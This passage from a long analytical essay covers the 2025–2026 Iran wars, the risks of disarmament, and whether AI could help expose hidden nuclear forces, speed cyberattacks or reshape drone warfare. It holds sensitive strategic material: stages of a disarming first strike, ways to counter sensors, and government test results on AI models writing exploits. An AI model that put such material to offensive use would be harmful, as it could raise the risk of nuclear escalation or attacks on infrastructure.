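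Being nearly able to build a bomb may be more dangerous than having no programme at all, because an opponent has a reason to attack soon and no nuclear retaliation to fear. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, the danger also depends on how much harm a war would do to the attacker, and Iran's ability to inflict harm had shrunk. Israel had killed most of Hezbollah's leaders in 2024 and had destroyed many of Iran's best air defences. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, an ally of Iran, had fallen from power that December. Iran was therefore falling further behind its enemies, but its uranium stock could have helped it close part of the gap.

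Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before Iran was due to hold another round of nuclear talks with the United States. On 22 June, American bombers also hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, while the Israeli attacks killed more than 1,000 people in Iran. Iran's response to the United States was much milder. It gave warning before firing 14 missiles at the American air base at Al Udeid in Qatar, and nobody was killed. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

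The strikes damaged the plants, but as Modern Diplomacy's *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2026) points out, nobody outside Iran could say where the nuclear material was. Inspectors had known roughly how much uranium Iran held and where, and they lost much of that knowledge after the attack. Debs and Monteiro had warned in 2013 that a limited strike was very unlikely to end the Iranian programme and might intensify it. They had also thought that a strike would do more harm than good. In June 2025 this looked too pessimistic, because the war had done the United States very little harm.

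### The war of 2026

At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and this time Iran did much more harm in return. An unpublished American army report, which CBS News reviewed, calls the first hours of Iran's retaliation the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. Allied defences intercepted most of the missiles and drones. But on 1 March one drone reached a command post in Kuwait undetected and killed six American soldiers, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026).

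Iran did more damage by attacking shipping. Its forces stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz for a long time with threats and attacks, according to AWP's *Iran droht mit Angriffen auf US-Stützpunkte auch in Europa*. The United States blockaded Iran's ports. By June the war had killed thousands of people and severely disrupted energy markets.

On 14 June, Pakistan announced that it had mediated an agreement, and the United States and Iran confirmed it. Hürriyet Daily News' *US and Iran reach deal to end war, reopen Hormuz* quotes its promise of an "immediate and permanent" end to military operations, including in Lebanon. Trump said he was lifting the blockade. Three days later he signed a text under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely at once. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal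 to end war* (2026) calls the waiver a major American concession. The two sides left the rest of the nuclear programme to further talks, according to Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk's *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (2026).

The agreement did not hold, and before the end of June the two sides had exchanged strikes and then agreed to stop. Gulf states allied with the United States had lost faith in its protection, which strengthened Iran's position in the strait, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). By early November American forces had been carrying out small attacks inside Iran for several weeks, mainly to protect merchant ships. According to Ynet's *Trump talks peace, US secretly strikes Iran*, American officials described the attacks as defensive and kept quiet about them so that Iran would not expect a return to full-scale war.

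The blockade was also back in force by November. Iran said it would not reopen the strait or begin nuclear talks until the United States lifted the blockade, stopped all fighting, released frozen assets and paid reparations. It also refused to let inspectors into the damaged nuclear sites until the war ended permanently. Its Houthi partners tightened their hold on the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, another important route for Saudi oil, according to CBS News' *Iranian official rules out U.N. inspections of damaged nuclear sites*. On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement. Iranian officials replied that nobody in the region would export oil if Iran could not.

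Iran's ability to close the strait did not prevent the attack in February. American and Israeli leaders may have discounted the threat because Iran had not carried it out in June 2025 and had hardly hurt the United States. Closing the strait gave Iran something to trade. It obtained an American waiver of oil sanctions within four months, at least on paper, while North Korea's nuclear weapons had brought it no comparable relief in 2019. Trump said in November that he was keeping to the status quo at the urging of neighbouring countries, which suggests the danger to the Gulf states also limited American action. So far, Iran has not submitted and the United States has not been able to impose the settlement it wants, but neither side has been deterred from smaller attacks.

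There is little public evidence about AI in these operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. This does not show that AI chose the targets, or that the attacks would have gone differently without it. Any advantage AI gave American forces was not enough to end the threat to shipping, find every drone or establish where the uranium was.

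### Why disarming may not bring safety

In October 2026, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, warned that a signed agreement would not protect the country from another American attack. "They break their promises," he said, according to The Indian Express' *US-Iran War Live News Updates*. The end of the 2015 agreement and an attack two days before a planned round of talks gave him reason for distrust.

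American power itself causes some of this distrust, which is the assurance dilemma that Pauly describes. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) conclude that a powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint. They support this with a survey in which Americans considered an imaginary dispute with China. The survey is only indirect evidence of how a threatened government would behave, but it does put citizens of a very strong state in the position of having to trust another power.

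Libya is the usual example of what can happen to a state that disarms. In December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and in March the United States, Britain, France and other countries began bombing his forces to protect civilians. Rebels captured and killed him in October. North Korea's foreign ministry said during the bombing that the Americans had used promises of security to disarm Libya before attacking it.

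This example deserves only limited weight. Libya was far from having a bomb in 2003, and many of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were still in their crates. If Gaddafi had kept the programme, he might still have had no weapon by 2011. Disarming also brought him several years of trade and diplomatic acceptance. The western governments intervened because of the revolt and the danger to Benghazi, and a nuclear weapon would not have stopped Libyans from rebelling. The events of 2011 also cannot explain why North Korea built the bomb, since it had tested two by then.

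But the objections only partly refute North Korea's point. A bomb could not have prevented the revolt in Libya, but it might well have deterred foreign countries from intervening by air. The United States had not promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people, and no American president could credibly have done so. A ruler with many enemies at home therefore has to consider, before giving up his weapons, future disputes unrelated to them. In 2018 the American national security adviser, John Bolton, made this harder for Kim to ignore by recommending the "Libya model" for North Korea. He meant the quick removal of the nuclear equipment, but North Korean officials responded by recalling how Gaddafi had died.

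Iraq is in some ways a more troubling example than Libya. It had given up its banned weapons before the United States invaded, although Saddam hid how completely he had done so. Opening everything to inspectors would have strengthened his case against an invasion, but it would also have shown Iran and his opponents at home how weak he was.

The two sides of such a bargain also differ in how easily they can take back what they give up. The United States can reimpose sanctions in a day and send its bombers back within weeks. A state that has diluted its uranium and dismantled its centrifuges may need months or years to recover what it had. Iran was to take such a step under the June 2026 agreement, in return for a waiver that Trump or a later president could withdraw. Iran could reduce its risk by disarming in stages, with a benefit at each stage. The United States would then face a partly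 armed Iran for longer, and Iran might be hiding material, so each government has a reason to want the other to go first.

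## Whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces

North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its government only while an attacker cannot be confident of finding them all. China and Russia also hide some of their weapons, on mobile launchers and submarines. Some writers now argue that a state with a large lead in AI could find these weapons, attack them, and shoot down any missiles that survived. Its rival would then lose its second-strike capability and have to give way or fight a war in which it could do little nuclear harm in return.

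*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale, 2026) sets out a detailed version of this argument, but covers only whether such an attack is technically possible. Its scenario is set between 2032 and 2038, when AI does most programming and routine office work in both the United States and China, but one of the two is well ahead. The leader's AI has to make satellites, sensors and interceptors much faster to design and cheaper to build, though it need not be superintelligent. The basic technologies already exist, but they cost too much or take too long to build at the necessary scale.

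As in Lieber and Press's simulation of an American strike on Russia, the attack would come in peacetime, without warning, when the defender's mobile launchers are in their garrisons. Only the submarines at sea would be hard to locate. The attacker would have to find those submarines, hit everything else before the defender could launch, and intercept whatever was left. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could prepare all this in two to five years.

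### Mobile missiles

In a crisis, a government can send its launchers onto roads and into shelters. To find them, an attacker would have to combine satellite images, radar, drone footage and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz writes that algorithms could process these sources quickly enough to track launchers in nearly real time.

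The software has to avoid false alarms as well as work quickly. Suppose 100 launchers are moving among 100,000 ordinary trucks, and a program recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the trucks for launchers. It would list about 1,100 targets, of which 99 are real. If better AI cut the false alarms to a tenth, the list would shrink to about 200 targets, which a large nuclear power could attack. The program would still miss one launcher, and 300 convincing dummies would lengthen the list to about 500.

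Some of the limits are physical. A camera cannot see a launcher inside a tunnel. A satellite in low orbit passes over a given place for only a few minutes, so continuous coverage requires many satellites. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away half an hour after a satellite photographs it. In *Може ли изкуственият интелект да промени ядреното сдържане* ("Can Artificial Intelligence Change Nuclear Deterrence"), Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that even very advanced systems could reliably find a missile hidden under a bridge.

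Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that the defender can also use AI, to work out which false signals would fool the attacker's software. A dummy launcher that gives off the right heat and radio signals probably costs far less than the sensors needed to expose it. Pimpale agrees that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects satellites and image analysis to locate most launchers.

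### Submarines

Submarines have been easier to find in the past than people often assume. During the Cold War, the United States laid underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines had to pass to get within range of American cities. The microphones gave a rough position, and American submarines and aircraft then searched the area. When longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay near home, the Americans towed microphones behind ships and tapped undersea communication cables. Pimpale quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

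If he was right, the Soviet Union's submarines were very vulnerable. But it also had nearly 1,400 missile silos, as well as mobile launchers and bombers, so the United States could not have disarmed it by sinking the submarines.

Submarines have since become quieter, and Pimpale thinks the United States has probably lost this ability against both Russia and China. Better microphones help only up to a point, because the sea is noisy. A ship can instead send out sound and listen for the echo, which works even against a silent submarine. But the range is only about 50 to 100 kilometres, and the sound reveals the ship's position. To cover a million square kilometres of ocean at once, a navy would need at least 30 such ships with a range of 100 kilometres, or almost 130 with a range of 50.

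AI could help by picking out fainter sounds, but Pimpale expects submarines to keep their advantage if only sonar improves. The attacker would have to combine sonar with underwater drones, magnetic sensors, and satellites that look for traces of a submarine's wake. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company OpenAI, describes long-standing efforts to use AI to separate a hull's magnetic signal from background noise. AI may also help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. The paper reports no confirmed breakthrough of this kind.

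Pimpale concludes that no single technology would be decisive, but that a combination could make submarines easy enough to find within two to four years. Manufacturing is the greatest uncertainty, since much of the knowledge needed to mass-produce sensors comes from experience that engineers and factory workers have never written down. Stefanick reached the opposite conclusion about the technology in a 2025 study that Pimpale cites, expecting new methods to help those hiding submarines more than those hunting them over the next 20 years.

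A defender can keep its missile submarines in waters that its own navy can guard, where a hunter would be in danger, as Russia and China already do. It can also send more submarines to sea. Longer-range missiles make home waters a more useful hiding place. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) reports that a missile test-fired from a Chinese submarine in July 2026 flew more than 7,200 kilometres. That is too short to reach the continental United States from waters near China, but the Pentagon believes China has replaced this type with a longer-range one on its deployed submarines.

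### Command systems

A government that plans to launch on warning has to detect the attack, inform its leaders, decide what to do and send the order before its silos are destroyed. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China, but one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten. Delaying one of these steps by a few minutes might let an attacker destroy most of the silos before their missiles launch, without disabling the whole chain of command.

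Pimpale considers this part of the attack the most feasible and the least dependent on AI, because the submarines and missiles already exist. AI could contribute most by finding weaknesses in the software that carries warnings and orders. But an attacker cannot be sure in advance that a break-in will work when it is needed. A defender that discovers an intruder in its network may also respond by dispersing its launchers and sending its submarines to sea, which would ruin the surprise.

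Keeping command computers physically separate from other networks makes a break-in harder. A government can also give commanders authority in advance to retaliate if they lose contact with the capital. And if it has submarines that are likely to survive, it can respond hours after the attack, so delaying its response by a few minutes helps the attacker much less.

Killing the leadership might gain the attacker time, which Pimpale guesses would be about ten minutes, while the military worked out who was in charge. But it would also remove the people best able to surrender, and the attacker would need someone to surrender if it hoped to prevent the use of the remaining weapons.

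An intrusion could also start a war that neither side planned. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese security experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the affected government might have only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked it.

### Missile defence

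Pimpale's scenario depends on missile defence because the attacker would almost certainly miss some of the enemy's weapons. Existing defences are far too weak to make up for that. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, and the shots succeeded or failed independently, it would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping any one warhead. But it would run out after 11 warheads, and its chance of stopping all 11 would be only 63 per cent.

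AI would have to make interceptors much cheaper as well as more accurate. Pimpale imagines thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, at a price a superpower could afford. So many are needed in orbit because most of them would be over the wrong part of the world at any given moment.

Good defences would greatly improve an attacker's prospects. In the example of 100 launchers that each have a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, defences that stopped half of the surviving missiles would leave only an 8 per cent chance that none got through. Defences that stopped 95 per cent would raise that chance to about 78 per cent, again assuming that the results are independent. The attacker would still run a 22 per cent risk of losing at least one city.

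Deploying 100,000 interceptors would be hard to hide, although Pimpale suggests that a government might disguise some space weapons as ordinary satellites. The defender could respond with more warheads and decoys, attack the satellites, or use weapons that avoid missile defences. Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, the Poseidon, that might lie near an enemy's coast for years, though Horowitz notes disagreement about whether it exists. In January 2025, President Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a much larger American defence against missiles and aircraft. That gives rivals a reason to start on such countermeasures now.

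### An attack that cannot be rehearsed

Fearon doubts that AI will make a disarming strike possible. He gives his reasons in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The attack would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, isolate its computers and find other ways to deliver its bombs. Fearon therefore thinks even a state with a huge economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear rival.

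An attacker can test some parts of a disarming strike in advance. It can follow a rival's submarines for years and check its predictions against where they return to port, as the United States may have done in the 1980s. But it cannot know how the rival's officers would behave in the first ten minutes of a nuclear attack, or whether a flaw in their software will still be there when the attack begins. If finding the launchers, finding the submarines, delaying the order to retaliate and intercepting the surviving missiles each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, there would be only a 66 per cent chance that all four worked.

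Winter-Levy and Lalwani similarly argue that an attacker would have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, at sea and in the air simultaneously, with no margin for error. Destroying 95 per cent of a large arsenal would still leave enough warheads to destroy several cities.

Pimpale replies that strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. An attacker with very good missile defences could tolerate missing a submarine, and one that found every submarine would need fewer interceptors. This is a fair objection to simply multiplying the four probabilities, but it holds only if the failures are unrelated. A defender that had learned how the attacker's AI recognised targets might hide many weapons at once and fool the interceptors as well.

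Fearon's argument applies best to states with large and varied forces. A country with a few dozen warheads and no reliable submarines has fewer ways to recover if an attacker learns where its launchers are hidden.

### How quickly each side could adapt

The two camps agree on much of the physics but disagree most about whether the leading state could build its new weapons before the other side found a way to counter them.

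Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the present rate. The United States is planning 12 new Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, sensors would already be 50 years ahead of those it would otherwise have faced at retirement. Pruet and colleagues say that no military institution has experience adapting this quickly.

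The tenfold increase is an assumption, and scientists disagree about how much AI will speed up research. Pruet and colleagues cite Microsoft's aim of compressing 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, but also Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down if it lets researchers make good predictions from wrong theories, because they would then keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues think the evidence for faster science is growing, but that there are still very few measurements.

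Even if AI designs a sensor in an afternoon, someone has to build it and test it at sea. Pimpale accepts that such experiments would eventually limit the pace of progress, however capable the AI became. Armed forces then have to learn to use the new equipment, which Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) predicts will take years rather than months. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, has argued that abundant AI is of no use to armed forces that cannot absorb it.

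These delays affect both sides, so the outcome depends on what each has to build. Pimpale expects new satellites to take at least a year or two and new submarines at least five to seven, even with excellent AI. Detection would therefore improve faster than the submarines. But the defender can sometimes respond without new submarines, by sending existing ones on patrol more often, dispersing its launchers, digging tunnels and making decoys.

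Suppose the leader needs four years to build the whole system and its rival notices after one. If the rival responds with a new submarine that takes six years, the submarine will be ready in year seven, and the leader will have had three years in which it could attack. If the rival responds with decoys and extra patrols that take two years, they will be ready in year three, before the leader has finished. But if the leader hides its work until the system is complete, the decoys and patrols won't be ready until year six, which leaves the rival exposed for two years.

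Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished a two-to-five-year building programme, and could use it to design countermeasures. Pimpale expects one country to pull further ahead, partly because AI that helps with AI research would speed up the leader most and governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies. The leader could then respond to countermeasures faster than its rival could devise new ones.

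The sceptics have the stronger case for the next few years. The attacker would need several new systems to work together, and the defender could spoil the plan by improving any one of its means of retaliation. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also point out that nuclear states have found ways to protect their forces at every stage since the atomic age began. But that record includes no case of one side doing science ten times faster than the other, so it is a weaker guide if AI research speeds up as much as Pruet and colleagues suppose.

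### What Chinese researchers fear

A government may act as if it were vulnerable even when it is not. Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, regardless of what it can really do. In another chapter, Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

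In November 2026, Chris Buckley of *The New York Times* reported on more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, he found widespread concern that AI could help American forces detect, track and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper China fears that any weapon could be attacked as soon as it leaves its hiding place or starts to move. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said China has to consider whether, in an extreme situation, the United States would rely on AI reconnaissance, precise strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* reports both comments.

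Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* makes clear that this figure comes from a scenario about how fast American leaders might decide. Al Bayan instead presents it as the time available for decisions in nuclear crises generally.

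The review is good evidence that Chinese researchers are worried. As La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) observes, the review does not show that AI can already find hidden or moving missiles. It also includes no official statement from the Chinese government. Researchers at military institutes may have reasons to emphasise a threat that their own work would help to counter. Still, China's leaders probably hear similar arguments when they decide how many missiles to build.

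The opposite mistake is possible too. If the United States secretly learned to track every Chinese submarine, China's leaders would still believe they could retaliate. They might stand firm, as Russia's leaders did in 1904, in a crisis where they would have given way had they known the truth. A secret capability therefore cannot bring peace by making a rival submit. Pimpale recognises that the leading state could instead reveal what it had built in the hope that its rival would give in without a fight, but this would also show the rival what it needed to counter.

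### Confidence and risk-taking

Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability depends mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike capability. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can take time to check a warning, but one that expects to lose everything in the first few minutes has a reason to automate its response, even if it knows the software makes mistakes. Horowitz therefore expects the least confident states to take the greatest risks with AI.

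He admits there is too little evidence to test this, because armed forces have only begun to use modern AI in nuclear systems. On this argument, a widening AI gap could be dangerous even if Fearon is right about the technology, because the leading state might frighten its rival into less careful nuclear arrangements without gaining any real ability to disarm it.

A leading state that believed its tracking software too readily might attack a rival that could still retaliate. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people expect too much of a new technology at first, then trust it too little once it has improved. During the first period, operators may stop looking for errors because they assume the machine is right.

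### More weapons and faster launches

The simplest response to fears of a disarming strike is to build more weapons and make them harder to find. The Jamestown Foundation, which follows Chinese military writing, reports that Chinese analysts see American plans to use AI in nuclear command systems as a threat to China's ability to retaliate. It expects China to make its nuclear forces more mobile and better at getting through defences. The Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, is already studying how AI could help these missiles evade interceptors.

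A larger force is safer against a first strike, but it can look threatening to the other side. Some American officials have concluded that China has abandoned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first and wants as many as the United States has. CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) calls these worst-case assumptions, which are possible but not necessarily the most likely. If the United States built more weapons because of these assumptions, Chinese researchers would have more reason for their own fears. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Chinese worries about AI could make the government less willing to limit its arsenal.

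Launch on warning protects silos without adding any missiles, but it makes false alarms more dangerous. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system registered sunlight reflected off clouds as American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. If a launch-on-warning system had a 1 per cent chance each year of leading to a mistaken launch, the risk over 30 years would be about 26 per cent. The system would make sense only if it prevented an even greater danger.

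AI might make such systems more accurate, but this would be hard to prove. No large nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones. An enemy might also feed it false data. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and distort decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic.

Chinese specialists may worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly trying to avoid missed detections. More recently, a Rocket Force research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. The Jamestown Foundation, which reports both findings, adds that Chinese researchers know about the risk of false alarms. China kept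 its warheads apart from its missiles for decades, so it had less need to worry about mistaken launches and may still be learning how to guard against them.

### Automated retaliation

A government that fears the sudden loss of its leaders can arrange for retaliation without them. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to do this. By most accounts, it would check for signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If no one replied, it would pass launch authority to other officers, who could decide whether to fire. According to a retired Soviet general whom Pimpale cites, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it because of the danger of accidental war. North Korea's 2022 law also provides for automatic retaliation, but does not specify how much of the process a machine would carry out.

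Such arrangements discourage attacks on the leadership, but full automation removes the person who might doubt a false warning, as Petrov did. If two rivals automated their responses, an error in one system could start a nuclear war before either government understood what had happened.

A government might want an automated system to make its threats more believable. Leaders have obvious reasons not to carry out a nuclear threat, but those reasons would not stop a machine. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in survey experiments with British members of parliament and ordinary citizens, using an imaginary crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that automating a nuclear threat could make it more credible and make people more willing to back down. Survey answers are weak evidence of what a government would do in a real crisis, but the result suggests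 that automation could tempt states that want to make demands as well as those that fear attack.

Horowitz does not expect most states to go this far. Leaders usually want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces test their equipment rigorously because they want it to work. The United States declared in 2022 that a person would remain involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use them, but no official talks on AI and nuclear decisions followed. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI.

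Such promises rule out the most extreme form of automation, but they do not cover the information the person in charge will receive. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told *The New York Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information about whether to launch. If a leader has five minutes to decide and cannot check the software's assessment in that time, human control may add little protection against a false alarm.

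## AI advantages that leave nuclear retaliation intact

A state with a large lead in AI might win almost any conventional battle yet be unable to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this position subnuclear dominance, which would let a state "project power widely and subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence". It uses "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that also overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the leader's mercy. Other writers call something similar a decisive strategic advantage, in which one state can secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position indefinitely.

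A state might achieve subnuclear dominance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or a new generation of drones. A strategic monopoly would require more, such as sensors that could find every submarine or defences that could stop every retaliatory missile.

An attack that spares a country's nuclear forces could still provoke nuclear retaliation, because the victim decides what deserves a nuclear response. A cyberattack that cut off a country's power and water for months could kill a great many people while leaving its missile submarines untouched. In 2018 the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack on its population or infrastructure. Russia's 2024 doctrine lists a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border among the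 conditions for nuclear use.

### What dominance would be worth

Dominance over a nuclear rival is worth most in small disputes. In the earlier example of the disputed province, suppose the dominant state holds half the province. It is certain to win any conventional fight, with a loss of 0.02, but it would lose 10 in a nuclear war. If it seizes a tenth of the province at a 0.5 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation, it gains 0.1 and loses 0.07 on average. If it tries to seize the rival's whole half, a 5 per cent risk is enough to make the attack not worthwhile, because the average loss of 0.52 exceeds the gain of 0.5.

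Even a small seizure of territory may be riskier for a dominant state than it was for Egypt in 1973. As Avey argued, an attack by a strong state is more alarming than one by a weak state, so the victim might consider using nuclear weapons sooner.

A dominant state can also use its forces defensively. If American drones and missiles could reliably sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait, the United States could deter an attack on Taiwan by denial, without threatening nuclear war.

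A state without nuclear weapons cannot impose the same limit. In the first example of the province, the strong side had a 0.9 chance of winning and expected war losses equal to 0.05 of the province's value, so it preferred war to any share below 0.85. If new weapons raise its chance to 0.98 and cut its expected losses to 0.01, it prefers war to any share below 0.97, including the 0.85 it accepted before. The weaker side can avoid war by conceding a larger share, but by Powell's reasoning the danger of war rises if the division no longer matches the balance of power.

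A state that could win battles with little loss could still be harmed in other ways. In 2026 the United States had an enormous advantage over Iran and used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning, but Iran still stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. By Monteiro's reasoning, dominance would also push some smaller states to seek nuclear weapons, and the dominant state might attack before they succeeded.

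### Cyberattack and cyber defence

The best American models can already do some of the work of a skilled hacker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI, describes giving models 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser. The strongest models turned about half of these flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose. They also completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

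That network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. An attack on a whole country's infrastructure would involve thousands of different systems, many of them actively defended, and the attacker would want them to fail at the same time. The tests are evidence that AI can make hacking faster and cheaper, but much weaker evidence that it could carry out the sudden, comprehensive attack that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine.

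AI can also help defenders. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) considers which side AI favours in four contests, including cyber attack against cyber defence. Attackers have an advantage today because they need only one flaw among millions of lines of code. If AI writes software with far fewer flaws, the defender gains more than the attacker, according to ScienceBlog's summary of the study, *The Next War Will Be Won*. But an AI system that monitors a network is itself a target, and an intruder who controls it may control everything it protects.

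Whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace remains open. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a research review, does not attempt to predict the outcome. The answer may change over time, because power stations and hospitals keep old software for years, and attackers could exploit its flaws long before anyone replaces it. Even publishing a fix can help attackers. In October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

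Cyberweapons are also hard to use for compellence, because revealing one lets the rival repair the flaw it exploits, while keeping it secret gives the rival little reason to give way. They are therefore more useful for starting a war than for winning concessions without one.

### Many cheap drones or a few excellent ones

Armed forces can use AI to build better aircraft, or to build many cheap, pilotless ones. Burdette and colleagues think the second may matter more. In their example, 300 autonomous fighters face 950 simpler drones, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. They use the Lanchester square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because each extra aircraft adds firepower and gives the enemy another target. The fighters score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950²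 = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

The larger force may also be cheaper. The study estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost as much as about 200 of the better aircraft.

This result depends heavily on the assumed quality advantage. If each fighter were 11 times as lethal instead of nine times, the fighters would win. The figure of nine comes from comparing the German Me 262 jet with the American P-51 in 1945, and the researchers treat it as roughly the most that one side could achieve against a sophisticated opponent. One comparison from 1945 is weak evidence for a limit on what advanced AI could do, and the limit does not apply against a much weaker opponent. The square law also assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy. In a series of separate duels, each side's strength would be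 proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, and the fighters would win with a strength of 2,700 against 950.

If mass does prevail, factories may matter more than having the best AI model, because a simple attack drone does not need the most capable software. Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI are spreading to smaller states and armed groups, so the United States will not have the kind of lead in them that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to destroy or damage several long-range bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although some of these aircraft could carry them.

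Better AI would still help, especially where radio links fail. In his 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre observed that most drones in Ukraine had remote pilots and were useless without a link to them. A drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams the signal.

### Intelligence and planning

AI that sorts images and signals quickly enough to track missile launchers would also help on an ordinary battlefield, where it could suggest what to attack next. An army that makes several good decisions a day while its opponent makes one may win without better weapons, but only if it has an accurate picture of the battlefield.

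Burdette and colleagues doubt that AI will make war transparent. They describe "fog of war machines", software that coordinates decoys and fake radio traffic and moves real troops during gaps in satellite coverage. They also argue that AI cannot analyse information its sensors never collected. Their weaker argument is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method guarantees a quick exact answer in every large case. Commanders can often manage with an approximate answer.

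The same shortage of information limits how far AI will centralise command. A computer at headquarters might plan better than any general, but it would lack some of the information that units at the front have, and those units would not know the whole plan. The study therefore predicts that armies will keep the existing compromise, in which senior officers set goals and local ones decide how to reach them.

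A faster AI system can also hurt the state that has it, which might make the same mistakes sooner. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that shorter decision times make human error more likely and that poor data can add to the confusion of war.

### The stability–instability paradox

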